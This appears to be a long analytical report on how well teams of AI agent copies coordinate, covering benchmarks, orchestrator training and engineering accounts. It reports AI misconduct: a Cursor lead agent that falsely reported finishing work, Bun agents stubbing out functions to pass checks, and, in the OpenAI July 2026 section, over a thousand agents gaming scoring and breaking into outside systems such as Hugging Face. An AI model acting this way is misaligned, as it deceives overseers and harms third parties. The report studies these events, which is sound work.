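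### Are teams catching up?

On BrowseComp, teams have improved about as fast as single agents, and the best teams may have improved slightly faster. This evidence comes mainly from three models made by one company, which also ran the tests. No one appears to have published both single-agent and team scores across model generations for work in which separate pieces have to fit together. The published results for CooperBench, the test in which two agents add features to the same program, and HiddenBench, the test of scattered facts, don't allow this comparison for the leading models of 2026.

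Teams could plausibly fall behind as models improve, because more of a fixed set of questions becomes easy and a team has less to add. Anthropic sorted the BrowseComp questions by how often earlier Claude models had answered them correctly. Five copies of Opus 4.8 were no faster than one on questions those models always got right, but the median speed-up was about threefold on questions they got right less than half the time. This reasoning holds only while the tasks stay the same, and it also makes a weak version of Kim and colleagues' 45% threshold plausible.

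A fixed test can also mislead as models improve. Khatua and colleagues found that the performance gap between one agent and two was largest on CooperBench tasks of medium difficulty. A weak model fails hard tasks with or without a partner, and two agents can complete easy tasks even if they coordinate somewhat poorly. As tasks that were once hard become medium and then easy, the gap could widen and later shrink even if the models' ability to work together doesn't change.

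A better measure counts only tasks where each agent can build its own feature alone. In the October 2026 conference version of their paper, Khatua and colleagues report that the best models still fail about half the time on these tasks. If newer models failed less often, the improvement would be much harder to attribute to individual coding skill.

The same version adds a test of human programmers. Human pairs solved nine tasks out of ten under the same constraints, while the agents solved three. This is the strongest evidence so far that copies can have more trouble working together than people do, and it suggests that the separate workspaces alone are unlikely to explain the agents' failures. However, the agents' result is close to GPT-5's 28% in the first version, so it may not hold for the models of late 2026.

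The clinic results fit the conjecture by Cemri and colleagues that better models alone will not remove coordination failures. But they are a limited test of it because they cover only one generation of models, and the better instructions show that some of the failures are easy to fix.

### Training a model to coordinate

Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that the CooperBench researchers believe the problem can be solved through training rather than better prompts. That seems to underrate prompts, given how much three instructions helped the clinic teams. But someone had to watch those teams fail before writing the instructions, and a trained skill might also help with failures that nobody has foreseen. Training would also suit copies particularly well, because once a developer has trained a skill into the weights, every copy has it, whereas a company has to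 teach teamwork to each employee.

The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, software scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used it to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, to act as an orchestrator. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the reward as:

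r = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

Here r_perf rewards the quality of the result, r_parallel rewards running subagents at the same time, and r_finish rewards subagents for completing their assignments. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the r_parallel and r_finish bonuses. Moonshot annealed these weights, which means it changed them in stages. Annealing normally phases such bonuses out so that the result counts most in the end.

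Each bonus addresses a way training could go wrong. An orchestrator rewarded only for results might learn to do everything itself, because delegation often fails at first. A bonus for parallel work encourages it to delegate, but it could then collect the bonus by starting subagents that achieve nothing, which the survey calls *pseudo-parallelism*. The bonus for finished assignments reduces the incentive to do this, as does a measure called critical steps, which tracks the longest chain of work instead of the agents' total work.

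Suppose an orchestrator takes 2 steps to divide a job, and its three subagents then take 10, 12 and 30 steps. The total is 54, but the critical steps are 2 + 30 = 32, because the job cannot end before the slowest subagent finishes. Adding a fourth subagent that repeats another's work would leave the figure at 32. Dividing the same 52 steps into parts of 18, 17 and 17 would cut it to 20. A better division of the work therefore improves the score, but extra activity alone does not.

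Moonshot reports swarms of up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps, but the size of a team doesn't show how much it helps. *SwarmBench* (2026), an outside test, measured parallelism gain, which is the time the work would have taken in sequence divided by the time it actually took. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 ran more subagents at once than any other model tested, but its gain was no better than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

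Even that measure can overstate the benefit, because it counts work that wasn't needed. Three subagents that run the same search at the same time would show a gain of about three but save nothing. Kimi K2.5 seems more likely to work in parallel, but these results do not show that its training made teams faster than those of other models. The survey lists K2.5 with its successor, K2.6, and found no other company that had publicly described using reinforcement learning to train an orchestrator. Outsiders cannot repeat the method because too little of it is public.

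Kimi's published rewards concern how an orchestrator divides and directs work. CoSIR, the method in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), trains agents to share, request and use information, which is closer to the third part of the copy claim. After training, agents shared more of their private information on HiddenBench, and shared it earlier. The paper also applies the MAST labels to conversations from three models on three tests. Its percentages are shares of conversations, while those in the original audit are shares of all faults.

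| Fault | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored a teammate's input | 26.3% | 22.8% |
| Went ahead without needed clarification | 36.4% | 32.0% |
| Missing or incomplete verification | 51.3% | 45.9% |
| Information withholding | 18.5% | 18.7% |
| Repeated steps | 85.1% | 85.6% |

The gains are real but modest. The average conversation still contained 3.20 types of fault, down from 3.29. Oddly, withholding did not fall even though agents were sharing more. Perhaps they mentioned more facts overall but still left out the ones a teammate needed, or perhaps the label is too coarse to capture the change. Repeated steps, which the training did not target, remained the most common fault in the table.

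## Builders' accounts of large multi-agent projects

Companies that build agents have run teams of agents for days or weeks on a single project, and some of their engineers have published accounts of what broke and how they fixed it. These accounts can show that a failure happened and that the team later finished the job, but they rarely show which fix helped or whether one agent would have done as well. The companies also sell the agents they write about, and they have little reason to describe projects they abandoned. Their admissions of failure are probably more reliable than their claims of success, although describing a failure they have since fixed also helps them promote their product.

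### Dividing a search

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a Claude feature in which an orchestrator plans a search and subagents carry it out in parallel. Agents in early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions, searched endlessly for nonexistent sources, and distracted each other with updates.

The orchestrator's assignments were also too short. It told subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, and one studied the 2021 shortage of chips for cars while two others both studied supply chains in 2025. Each reading of the assignment was reasonable, but no subagent knew what the others had chosen. Similar agents may be especially prone to such duplication, because the same vague assignment is likely to lead them to the same first search.

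Anthropic fixed much of this by rewriting the orchestrator's instructions. Each assignment now had to state an objective, a format for the answer, the tools and sources to use, and the limits of the task. The instructions also called for one agent to find a simple fact, two to four subagents to make a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research. Anthropic also recommends that subagents save long results as files and send the orchestrator a reference, so that less information is lost in retelling. But the orchestrator still had to wait for each batch of subagents to finish, and could not redirect one that had gone the wrong way.

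A team with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's own research test. Few builders report any such comparison, and this one did not hold token use equal. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as an agent. Token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, a web-search test, and Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they use enough tokens. The 90.2% improvement is therefore good evidence that dividing a search lets a system use more computation than one agent can, but it is only weak evidence that a team does more with the same amount.

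Anthropic also warned that most coding jobs suited teams less well, because they have fewer parts that agents can work on separately.

### Decisions that nobody states

One day before Anthropic's post, Yan (2025), an engineer at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, explained in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* why coding work is hard to divide among agents. Yan imagines an orchestrator that must build a copy of Flappy Bird, a mobile game in which a bird flies between green pipes. The orchestrator assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that neither looks nor moves like the one in Flappy Bird.

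Yan argues that showing both subagents the original request is not enough, because the orchestrator has usually talked with the user and read files before it divides the job, and any detail from those steps can change what an assignment means. If both subagents get the orchestrator's full trace, they know which game they are building, but the bird and the background may still come out in different visual styles because neither subagent can see what the other does after the split.

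Yan's principle is that "actions carry implicit decisions". Code that draws a bird sets its colours, size and speed, even if the agent never states these as choices. Subagent A set the units in the discount job in the same way. Better message channels cannot carry these implicit decisions. This is a problem for the third part of the copy claim, that copies can exchange information easily, unless copies can share everything they do as they do it.

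Yan recommended using a single agent and, for long tasks, a second model to compress its history. He expected teams of agents to become practical once agents got better at communicating with people.

Ten months later, Yan (2026) partly changed his mind in *Multi-Agents*. He says that Cognition now uses several agents on a task, but that this works best when only one writes code and the others review or advise. Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin proposes, and about 58% of these bugs are severe. The reviewer performs best without the coding agent's context. Yan suggests this is because it does not inherit the coding agent's assumptions, and because models detect more when they have less text to process.

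This partly answers the worry that copies share blind spots, since an agent with the same weights but a different context can evidently catch some of the writer's mistakes. But Yan doesn't say how many bugs the reviewer missed, or how many a different model would have found. He also reports gains from letting Claude and GPT models consult each other on the hardest problems, because some models are better at particular jobs.

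Cognition has also built manager agents that divide a large task among other Devins. At first the managers gave overly detailed orders about code they did not know well. Subagents did not pass on discoveries that other subagents needed, which Yan attributes to training that had never required it. Agents also assumed that they shared information with their subagents when they did not. So the copies lacked each other's context and sometimes failed to allow for this. Yan says that each of these problems took dedicated work to fix and that Cognition is still improving on all of them.

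### Locks, planners and workers

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried the more ambitious arrangement of having many agents write code at once. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that a team of agents wrote a web browser of more than a million lines in close to a week in early 2026.

Cursor's first design had no orchestrator. All the agents had equal status and shared a file that listed who was doing what. An agent would read the file, claim a task and update its entry. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, the software used a lock, which gives one agent the sole right to change something until that agent releases the lock.

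Some agents held the lock for too long, forgot to release it, or changed the file without it. Even when an agent used the lock correctly, the others had to wait, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three (one to three in Lin's later account). Careful agents would have avoided these mistakes, but they would still have had to wait for each other, which limits how much extra agents can add, however capable they are.

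Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an agent's change only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This removed the waiting, but the agents chose small, safe changes, and none took on the hard parts or responsibility for the whole program. These agents had no competing interests of the kind that might lead members of a human team to shirk, so the case is further evidence that shared goals are not enough to get the hard work done.

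Separate roles worked better. Planners studied the code and created tasks, workers completed them, and a judge decided after each round whether to continue. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that this took several more attempts to get right. In one version, a planner fixed the whole plan in advance, and the team could not adjust when the plan proved wrong. In the next, a single lead agent was responsible for planning, assigning, reviewing and merging. It paused at random, stopped running agents, did work itself and falsely reported that it had finished. Lin thinks it had too many roles.

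In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Each worker has its own copy of the code and never talks to other workers. When it finishes, it sends the planner that asked for the work a single report, including any concerns and unexpected findings. Planners can learn from all the agents below them without hundreds of agents messaging each other.

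Cursor also removed an agent that had checked and merged everyone's changes, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. The company stopped requiring the program to be free of errors after every change. Under that rule, one small mistake could halt the project while many agents tried to fix it and overwrote each other's repairs. With some errors allowed, the error rate stayed low and steady, and the team left the final clean-up to a later pass.

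The browser was not a finished product. A Cursor engineer told Fortune (2026) that he "wouldn’t download it and delete Chrome today". Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026) shows that the company was offering long-running agents to paying customers a month after it announced the browser.

### The same job under two designs

Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, which Cursor published in July 2026, is closer to an experiment. It compares the earlier team design with a new one on the same task, using the same models and the same amount of time. The agents had to write a version of SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. They had no internet access and did not know which tests Cursor would use to grade them.

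After four hours, the new teams passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the mix of models. The old ones passed between 11% and 77%. The difference was most dramatic with Grok 4.5, an xAI model, in every role:

| Grok 4.5 team | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | Paused before two hours | Four hours |
| Merge conflicts | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
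| Main components of the program | 54, three of them for SQL | 9 |

In January, Lin reported that hundreds of workers could share one codebase "with minimal conflicts". The July result shows that success on one project guarantees little about another project or another model.

The three SQL components came from planners who unknowingly designed the same thing separately. Lin calls this split-brain design, and it is Yan's problem of unstated decisions on a larger scale. The new instructions require planners to make design decisions themselves and never to leave the same question to two branches of the team. Planners also record their decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision links to the document. The compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) checks these links. If two planners still contradict each other, another agent reconciles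 the documents.

Workers were bad at resolving merge conflicts, and usually overwrote the other agent's change or dropped their own, so Cursor gave this job to a neutral agent. Cursor also found that agents avoided changing central code even when it needed changing, so it allowed them to deliberately break other agents' work if they left a comment explaining why. Everything that relied on the old code then fails to compile, and each affected agent finds the comment when it looks into the error, so the agent that made the change does not have to know which agents to tell.

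Because the models stayed the same, Cursor's comparison is good evidence for the modest version of Cemri and colleagues' conjecture, that design affects how well a given model performs. But Cursor changed many things at once and apparently ran each design only once per mix of models, so the effect of any one change is unknown. Both designs eventually passed every test with Claude Fable 5 as planner and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 as workers, though the old design took 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908.

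Cursor had also planned to use GPT-5.6 Sol, but the newly released model fell into runaway spirals that Lin had not seen with the others, and the team ran out of time to adjust the model's instructions. Evidently, a newer model can need different instructions before its copies work together.

The comparison has no clear single-agent baseline. Lin mentions runs with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 "on their own", but Cursor graded those runs only informally, and they may have used teams of agents with the same model in every role.

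### Sixteen agents and one bug

Locks worked much better in a project at Anthropic. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the C programming language over two weeks in early 2026. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and cost just under $20,000 to produce.

The team had no orchestrator, and its agents could not message each other. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the software that stored the code rejected the second claim, and the second agent had to choose another task. After finishing a task, an agent merged its work with the others' and deleted the file.

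The type of lock probably explains much of the difference from Cursor. Each of Carlini's agents locked a single task, so an agent that held its lock for hours did not block agents that wanted other tasks, whereas at Cursor every agent needed the same coordination file. The compiler project was also easy to divide into separate tasks, because existing test suites contained many independent tests and each agent could pick a different failing one.

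The agents ran out of separate problems to work on when they began to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The kernel has to work as a whole, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, wrote their own fixes and overwrote each other's, which made them no more useful than a single agent.

Carlini split the work again using GCC, an established compiler he could trust to be correct. New test software compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the selected files. If it failed, the software could switch some of those files back to GCC and try again to narrow down the cause. Because agents now tested different selections, they found different bugs and could work in parallel. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and Carlini needed another technique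 to find those pairs.

The agents all hit the same bug because the kernel failed in the same place for everyone, which would also have happened to a mixed team or a team of people. Copies may be somewhat more likely to work on the same problem when they choose their own tasks. Carlini writes that each agent usually took the "next most obvious" problem, and identical models will often agree on which problem that is. In this case, randomly selecting files was enough to get the agents working on different problems.

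The finished compiler can build a working Linux kernel, but it relies on GCC for one step on ordinary PC processors, and its programs run more slowly than those GCC produces with optimisations turned off. Simon Willison quotes a review by Chris Lattner, a leading compiler designer, who likens it to "a competent textbook implementation" that a strong undergraduate team might write. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini tried hard to fix the remaining faults and concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model. Nobody tried the same job with one agent and the same budget.

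### Translating half a million lines

The largest of these projects to reach ordinary users is the translation of Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, and that the work mostly used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

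He ran about 50 workflows, each a loop that hands out tasks of one kind. In a typical loop, one agent wrote a change, two others looked for reasons why it was wrong, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning. So half of the agents in a typical loop checked another copy's work. This counts against the fourth part of the copy claim, that copies devote little effort to checking each other. But if review takes as little effort relative to the original work as Lin says, the number of agents overstates the effort that went into checking.

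Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. He had agents prepare a second guide, on how the program manages memory, and then tried the method on three files. When he started on all 1,448 files, the agents interfered with each other within about two minutes. They were sharing one folder and running commands that are harmless for a programmer working alone. One agent set aside all unsaved changes in the folder, another restored them, and then one discarded them.

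A separate folder for each agent would have filled the disk, so Sumner had Claude add a rule against these commands and any slow ones. The work resumed but was too slow, so he divided the agents among four folders, with 16 in each.

The first complete translation did not work at all. Once the agents had resolved circular dependencies between parts of the program, the Rust compiler produced a list of about 16,000 errors, which the software sorted by component and file and divided among the 64 agents. When the program compiled, Bun's existing tests became the next list of tasks. These tests contain more than a million individual checks and are written in TypeScript, so they could be run on both versions. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.

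The checks also needed supervision. Some agents were told to get every component to compile, and they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify the change. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

The translation introduced 19 known faults that got past the reviewers and the tests, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Copies might all miss such cases, but human reviewers could easily miss them too. Sumner guesses that three engineers would have needed a year for the work, which took 11 days and about $165,000 in computing costs. He did not test how far a single agent would have got.

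### A lenient manager

In Project Vend, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop. In the second phase (2025), the company added another Claude as chief executive to keep the shopkeeper's finances under control. The chief executive approved far more of the shopkeeper's requests to be generous to customers than it refused. Anthropic suspected that this was partly because both agents had been trained to be helpful.

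The two agents understood each other and agreed readily. But a manager is useful only if it sometimes disagrees with the agents it manages, and one trained in the same way as they were may not disagree when the fault comes from that training. The reviewers at Cognition and on the Bun project did better, perhaps because they were told to look for faults and could check code for definite errors. Whether a refund is too generous is more a matter of judgement. Anthropic did not run the shop with another company's model as manager, so we can only guess what role the shared weights played.

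### Tests in place of messages

The coding projects that went well used few direct messages. They needed another way to divide the work and to tell an agent when its part did not fit.

| Project | How the work divided | What checked it | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research system | By topic | No simple test | Rules for assignments and team size |
| Database | By part of the manual, as planners saw fit | The compiler, reviewing agents | The layout, the rules for shared decisions |
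| C compiler | By failing test, then by random sets of files | Existing test suites, GCC | The tests, the locks, the comparison with GCC |
| Bun | By file, then by error, then by failing test | The compiler, existing tests, reviewing agents | The guides, the workflows, the banned commands |

A test can replace a message because it works even when the sender doesn't realise that anyone needs the message. In the discount job, a test that applied a 15% code to a $40 jumper and checked for a price of $34 would have failed as soon as the orchestrator merged the two halves, and the wrong price would have suggested that the units were the problem.

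But somebody who knows the right result has to write that test. Bun and the C compiler could rely on tests that people had built up over years, and on older programs that already did the job correctly. Yan notes that the browser, the C compiler and a similar demonstration have a simple success criterion that a machine can check, which most real software lacks. Carlini says the tests must be nearly perfect or the agents will solve the wrong problem. The database project is a partial exception because its agents never saw the tests used to grade them, though they did have a manual that described in detail what the program should do.

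These successes are consistent with the experiments in which copies failed to fit two features together. Khatua and colleagues' agents could not run the combined program before the grading, whereas Carlini's and Sumner's agents could repeatedly test a shared version. Copies seem to work together well when each can see what is wrong from the work itself, and much less well when they have to rely on telling each other.

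### Who designed the organisation

People designed the layout in every one of these projects, and it took a lot of work. Carlini says he put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output for problems and changing the workflows when he found them. Lin writes that the browser team needed no help once its final run had started, but by then Cursor had rejected several designs and repeatedly rewritten the instructions. An early version of the browser had a structure that could never have grown into a complete browser, and Lin blames the original instructions for this.

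Models also did part of this work. Cursor's planners divided the project, and Claude wrote and edited Sumner's workflows at his request. Anthropic had an agent test faulty tools and rewrite their descriptions, and other agents then finished tasks 40% faster. A company also has to work out a good layout only once, since it can then give the same instructions to any number of copies. The human share of the work could therefore shrink quickly on jobs that resemble earlier ones.

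Humans were still largely responsible for noticing when the organisation itself had failed. Sixteen agents kept fixing the same kernel bug until Carlini changed the tests, and Cursor's engineers had to pause the Grok team while its conflicts were still accelerating. No group of agents in these projects recognised that its way of working together had failed and replaced it with a better one.

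## The investigation of agents that organised themselves at OpenAI in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The company meant each agent to work alone, but a group of them changed how it worked several times over a few days, unlike the agents in the builders' projects. During the tests, agents cheated and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident matters for the copy claim because more than a thousand agents found each other, divided up work and made rules without a human designer.

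The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

### What the investigators could see

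The investigators had about 1,300 traces, which included the agents' private reasoning, and a copy of the message board the agents had used. To check how complete the traces were, they picked 100 messages at random and linked 99 of them to an agent in their set. They estimate they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

Many traces ran to millions of tokens, and the three investigators could not read everything in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages. One missed a large part of the data when it drew a figure, and another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. One investigator half-seriously called the effort a "slop-vestigation", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

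The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that the summaries may "exaggerate the impressiveness and coordination of agent activities". They ran one automated search for team structures and coordination, but didn't have time to read and use much of what it found. Their counts of messages and agents are therefore more reliable than their judgements of how well the group worked together.

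### From one request for help to a division of labour

OpenAI began the tests on July 7 and launched tens of thousands of agents. Each had its own task in a closed environment, but they all fetched software from the same internal store, where some noticed signs of the others. On the evening of July 8, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and used the store to leave a short request for ideas.

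Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the break-in at Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on one unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The founder's first message was so short that an outsider would have struggled to understand it, but other agents seemed to understand it at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that these agents could infer what it left out because they were the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. If so, copies have an advantage in communicating with each other. But Wijk and colleagues did not compare messages between copies with messages between the two models, so the similar tasks might explain the agents' understanding just as well.

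The group resembled the loose arrangement that Reid and colleagues describe, in which agents with separate tasks have to discover each other before they can work together. At first, its only structure was a list that every agent could read and add to. About ten hours after the board began, a second agent arrived with the founder's task but a much larger budget. The investigators call it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name.

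The founder sent the newcomer a file of notes, from which the newcomer learned that it did not need to repeat one of the founder's checks. Although the two agents were nearly identical and had the same task, the second still needed the file to find out what the first had learned.

The newcomer became the group's most prominent coordinator. In its reasoning, it noted "too many duplicate efforts", and it sent out hundreds of assignments, which the recipients often divided further. It issued about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, though its share fell from closer to 20% at the start to about 5% by July 11. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated in one of its assignments. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

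The other 90% of assignments came from other agents, so the group had many managers and no single orchestrator. Other agents took the lead in coordinating the break-in, and many participants specialised in one part of it.

The agents' roles depended partly on the budgets that OpenAI had set. The coordinator could plan for days because it had a large budget. It often made another long-running agent a recruiter, to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to take part in risky experiments. Nearly all of these agents had the same weights, so their different roles must have come mostly from their tasks, their budgets and what they had read.

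The group could also change direction quickly. After one agent reported a breakthrough on July 11, the share of agents on the board that took part in the break-in rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. The AI analysts labelled the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and only 25 of these agents mentioned an assignment from another agent. Because copies have the same skills, hundreds of agents could use a discovery as soon as they had read how it worked. This strongly supports the second part of the copy claim, shared skills, though the advantage depends on someone first writing the discovery down.

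### Rules that the agents made themselves

The agents soon gave themselves names and began to label messages as questions, requests, answers or results. They later added conventions in response to problems that came up as the group grew.

| Convention | Problem it addressed | Count to July 13 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files sent in pieces | Notes and tools were too long for one message | 5,161 files | Many files were incomplete |
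| Mailboxes | The main list had become too long | 19,504 messages | Agents had to learn that a mailbox existed |
| Ownership, holds, vetoes and other coordination messages | Agents could disrupt each other's work | 3,810 messages | Nothing forced an agent to obey |
| Signatures | Any agent could post under any name | 429 messages | Agents did not always check them |

The counts are approximate because they come from search patterns that AI analysts mostly wrote. About 23% of all the files the investigators identified, including some sent after July 13, were incomplete or corrupted. Some agents may have stopped partway through sending a file.

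The mailbox is an example of how slowly a good idea could spread among the agents. On July 9, one agent made a folder for messages addressed to it and announced this mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent, apparently unaware of the first, had the same idea, and its partner left a message in the new mailbox five hours after that. The first agent that clearly copied the idea from another agent did so about 13 hours after the original mailbox appeared.

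Identical models may well be more likely to invent the same thing twice, but the other copies did not automatically learn of either invention. An engineer at Cursor or Anthropic could have added the mailbox to every agent's instructions at once, whereas the July group had to spread it by announcement and example.

Ownership meant that one agent was responsible for a shared file or project. A hold was a request for others to wait, and a veto was an instruction not to go ahead. In the best example, a file that a team needed disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had its own copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write the file. It tested its copy, looked up what another agent had done in a similar emergency, announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate and agreed to leave the file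 alone.

A veto could also restrain an agent. One agent asked the board whether it could email an outsider to request access to some data. Another agent vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it.

The agents adopted signatures last, on July 13, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. An agent coordinating work that day published a public key, a number that anyone can use to check a signature, and signed its messages with a matching private key that it kept secret. Other agents could then confirm that whoever had published the key had also written the message. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys. The scheme could not prove that an agent had a right to the name it first claimed, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

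These signatures count against the fourth part of the copy claim, that copies can trust each other and need few checks. For more than four days the agents mostly accepted the names on the board without checking them, but they eventually built a safeguard that human organisations also need. Even if every copy is trustworthy, other copies cannot tell from a message alone which copy wrote it or whether that copy has the authority it claims.

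### Agents that gave up their own tasks

Some experiments were likely to end the run of the agent that tried them. An agent working alone would have stopped running before it could learn the result, but in a group, the other agents could see what happened.

This is one reason Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached results that even a very long-lived single agent of similar ability probably would not have. They say they cannot tell without further experiments how difficult those results were, or how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. Nobody has given a single agent, or the same number of isolated agents, a comparable budget. Their judgement is convincing for experiments that only a group could learn from, but much less certain for the rest of the work.

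Agents did not always volunteer readily. One had promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds of others, and the first agent appears to have gone ahead. An agent that still had a very large budget agreed to end its run early after others pressed it. But the agent that first proposed one kind of experiment withdrew shortly before its turn because it thought the risk to its own task outweighed the likely benefit.

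Wijk and colleagues did not notice any agents free-riding, or benefiting from the others' work while doing only what helped themselves. This is the best evidence in the incident for the first part of the copy claim, shared goals, but it is weaker than it looks because the agents lost little by sharing. If one agent learned how to pass its test, others could use the same knowledge without reducing its score. By contrast, when *Worse Together* made agents share a computing budget that was too small for all their users, some agents stopped each other's jobs.

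Many volunteers also believed they had already disqualified themselves and so had almost nothing to lose. The labelled reasons for joining the break-in also suggest mixed motives. Of the 100 agents, 97 wanted information about how OpenAI would score them, and 21 mentioned helping others or the group. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check the labels in detail.

### Where the coordination broke down

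A hold on the board was only a request, unlike the task locks in Carlini's project, which software enforced. One agent noted that many others were violating a hold that it was still obeying. Another told everyone to wait, then discovered that someone had changed its shared code just before a job was due to run the code.

The veto had a similar weakness. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. The other agents were busy with their own work, so their silence was not good evidence that they agreed.

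Agents kept duplicating work even though a coordinator was trying to prevent it. At least three agents seem to have solved one technical problem before the agent whose solution spread, though the reconstructed times may be wrong. The later agent had posted a package that others could use immediately, and Wijk and colleagues found no sign that two of the earlier agents had done the same. If that is why the later solution spread and the earlier ones did not, the group solved the same problem several times because the first copies to solve it did not share their solutions in a usable form.

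The agents also acted on poorly supported theories. Their environments sometimes restarted unexpectedly, and many agents wanted to predict when. Discussion helped the group reject an early theory that memory errors were the cause, because other agents reported restarts without any memory problem. But then one agent inferred a regular schedule from very few cases and told a team to prepare for the next restart, which did not come when predicted. Two days later, a different agent convinced others to speed up their plans because of another forecast, which was also wrong.

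### A false belief that the whole group shared

The group's worst mistake came from its expectations about scoring, not from a lost or garbled message. In a summary posted the next day under the same title as the full report, Greenblatt (2026) says that within four hours the agents had found a general way to produce correct answers without solving their tasks. They did not think these answers would pass, because their instructions said that they would fail unless they used the intended method, and a published paper about the test led them to expect a scorer that would read their traces and disqualify cheats.

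OpenAI did not use such a scorer. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the agents could have received perfect scores by submitting the answers they already had.

The group spent days trying to make its answers acceptable to a check that did not exist. The investigators believe this accounted for most of the activity on the board between the evening of July 9 and the start of the break-in. The break-in was mainly a search for information about the scorer, and it turned up little that was useful for that purpose. Most of the agents' work was therefore unnecessary for their shared aim. The investigators did not look closely at the agents' final submissions, so some agents may have passed with these answers after all.

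Good communication helped the mistake to spread. In its message to its successor, the founder passed on its belief about strict scoring along with its sound findings. Agents warned newcomers not to look at the answers to their own tasks, because they thought that just seeing one would disqualify an agent. An agent that considered itself disqualified also seemed to have little to lose by giving up its run for the group, so it might do so even when it had an answer that would have passed.

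No agent seems to have known how OpenAI scored the test, so better sharing could not have supplied that information. In the discount job and the hidden-profile tasks, by contrast, some member of the team had the missing fact. The agents needed to submit a doubtful answer and see whether it passed, but an agent's run ended when it submitted. The coordinator organised experiments partly to get around this. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, the group learned a little about how the scoring ran, but never found out whether a doubtful answer passed.

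Agreement among many agents didn't reduce the risk of error either, because they had all relied on the same instructions and the same paper. Reducing that risk would have required a new source of evidence. For example, if the paper had a 20% chance of being wrong about OpenAI's version of the test, a thousand agents who trusted it would all be wrong together 20% of the time, just as one agent would.

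The belief was reasonable given what the agents had read, and a mixed team or a group of people would probably have started with it too, so the blind spots that copies may share were not necessarily the cause. A different model might have questioned the belief sooner or proposed a better test. The incident cannot show whether one would have, because a group of copies and a mixed group never faced the same problem.

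### How the work stopped

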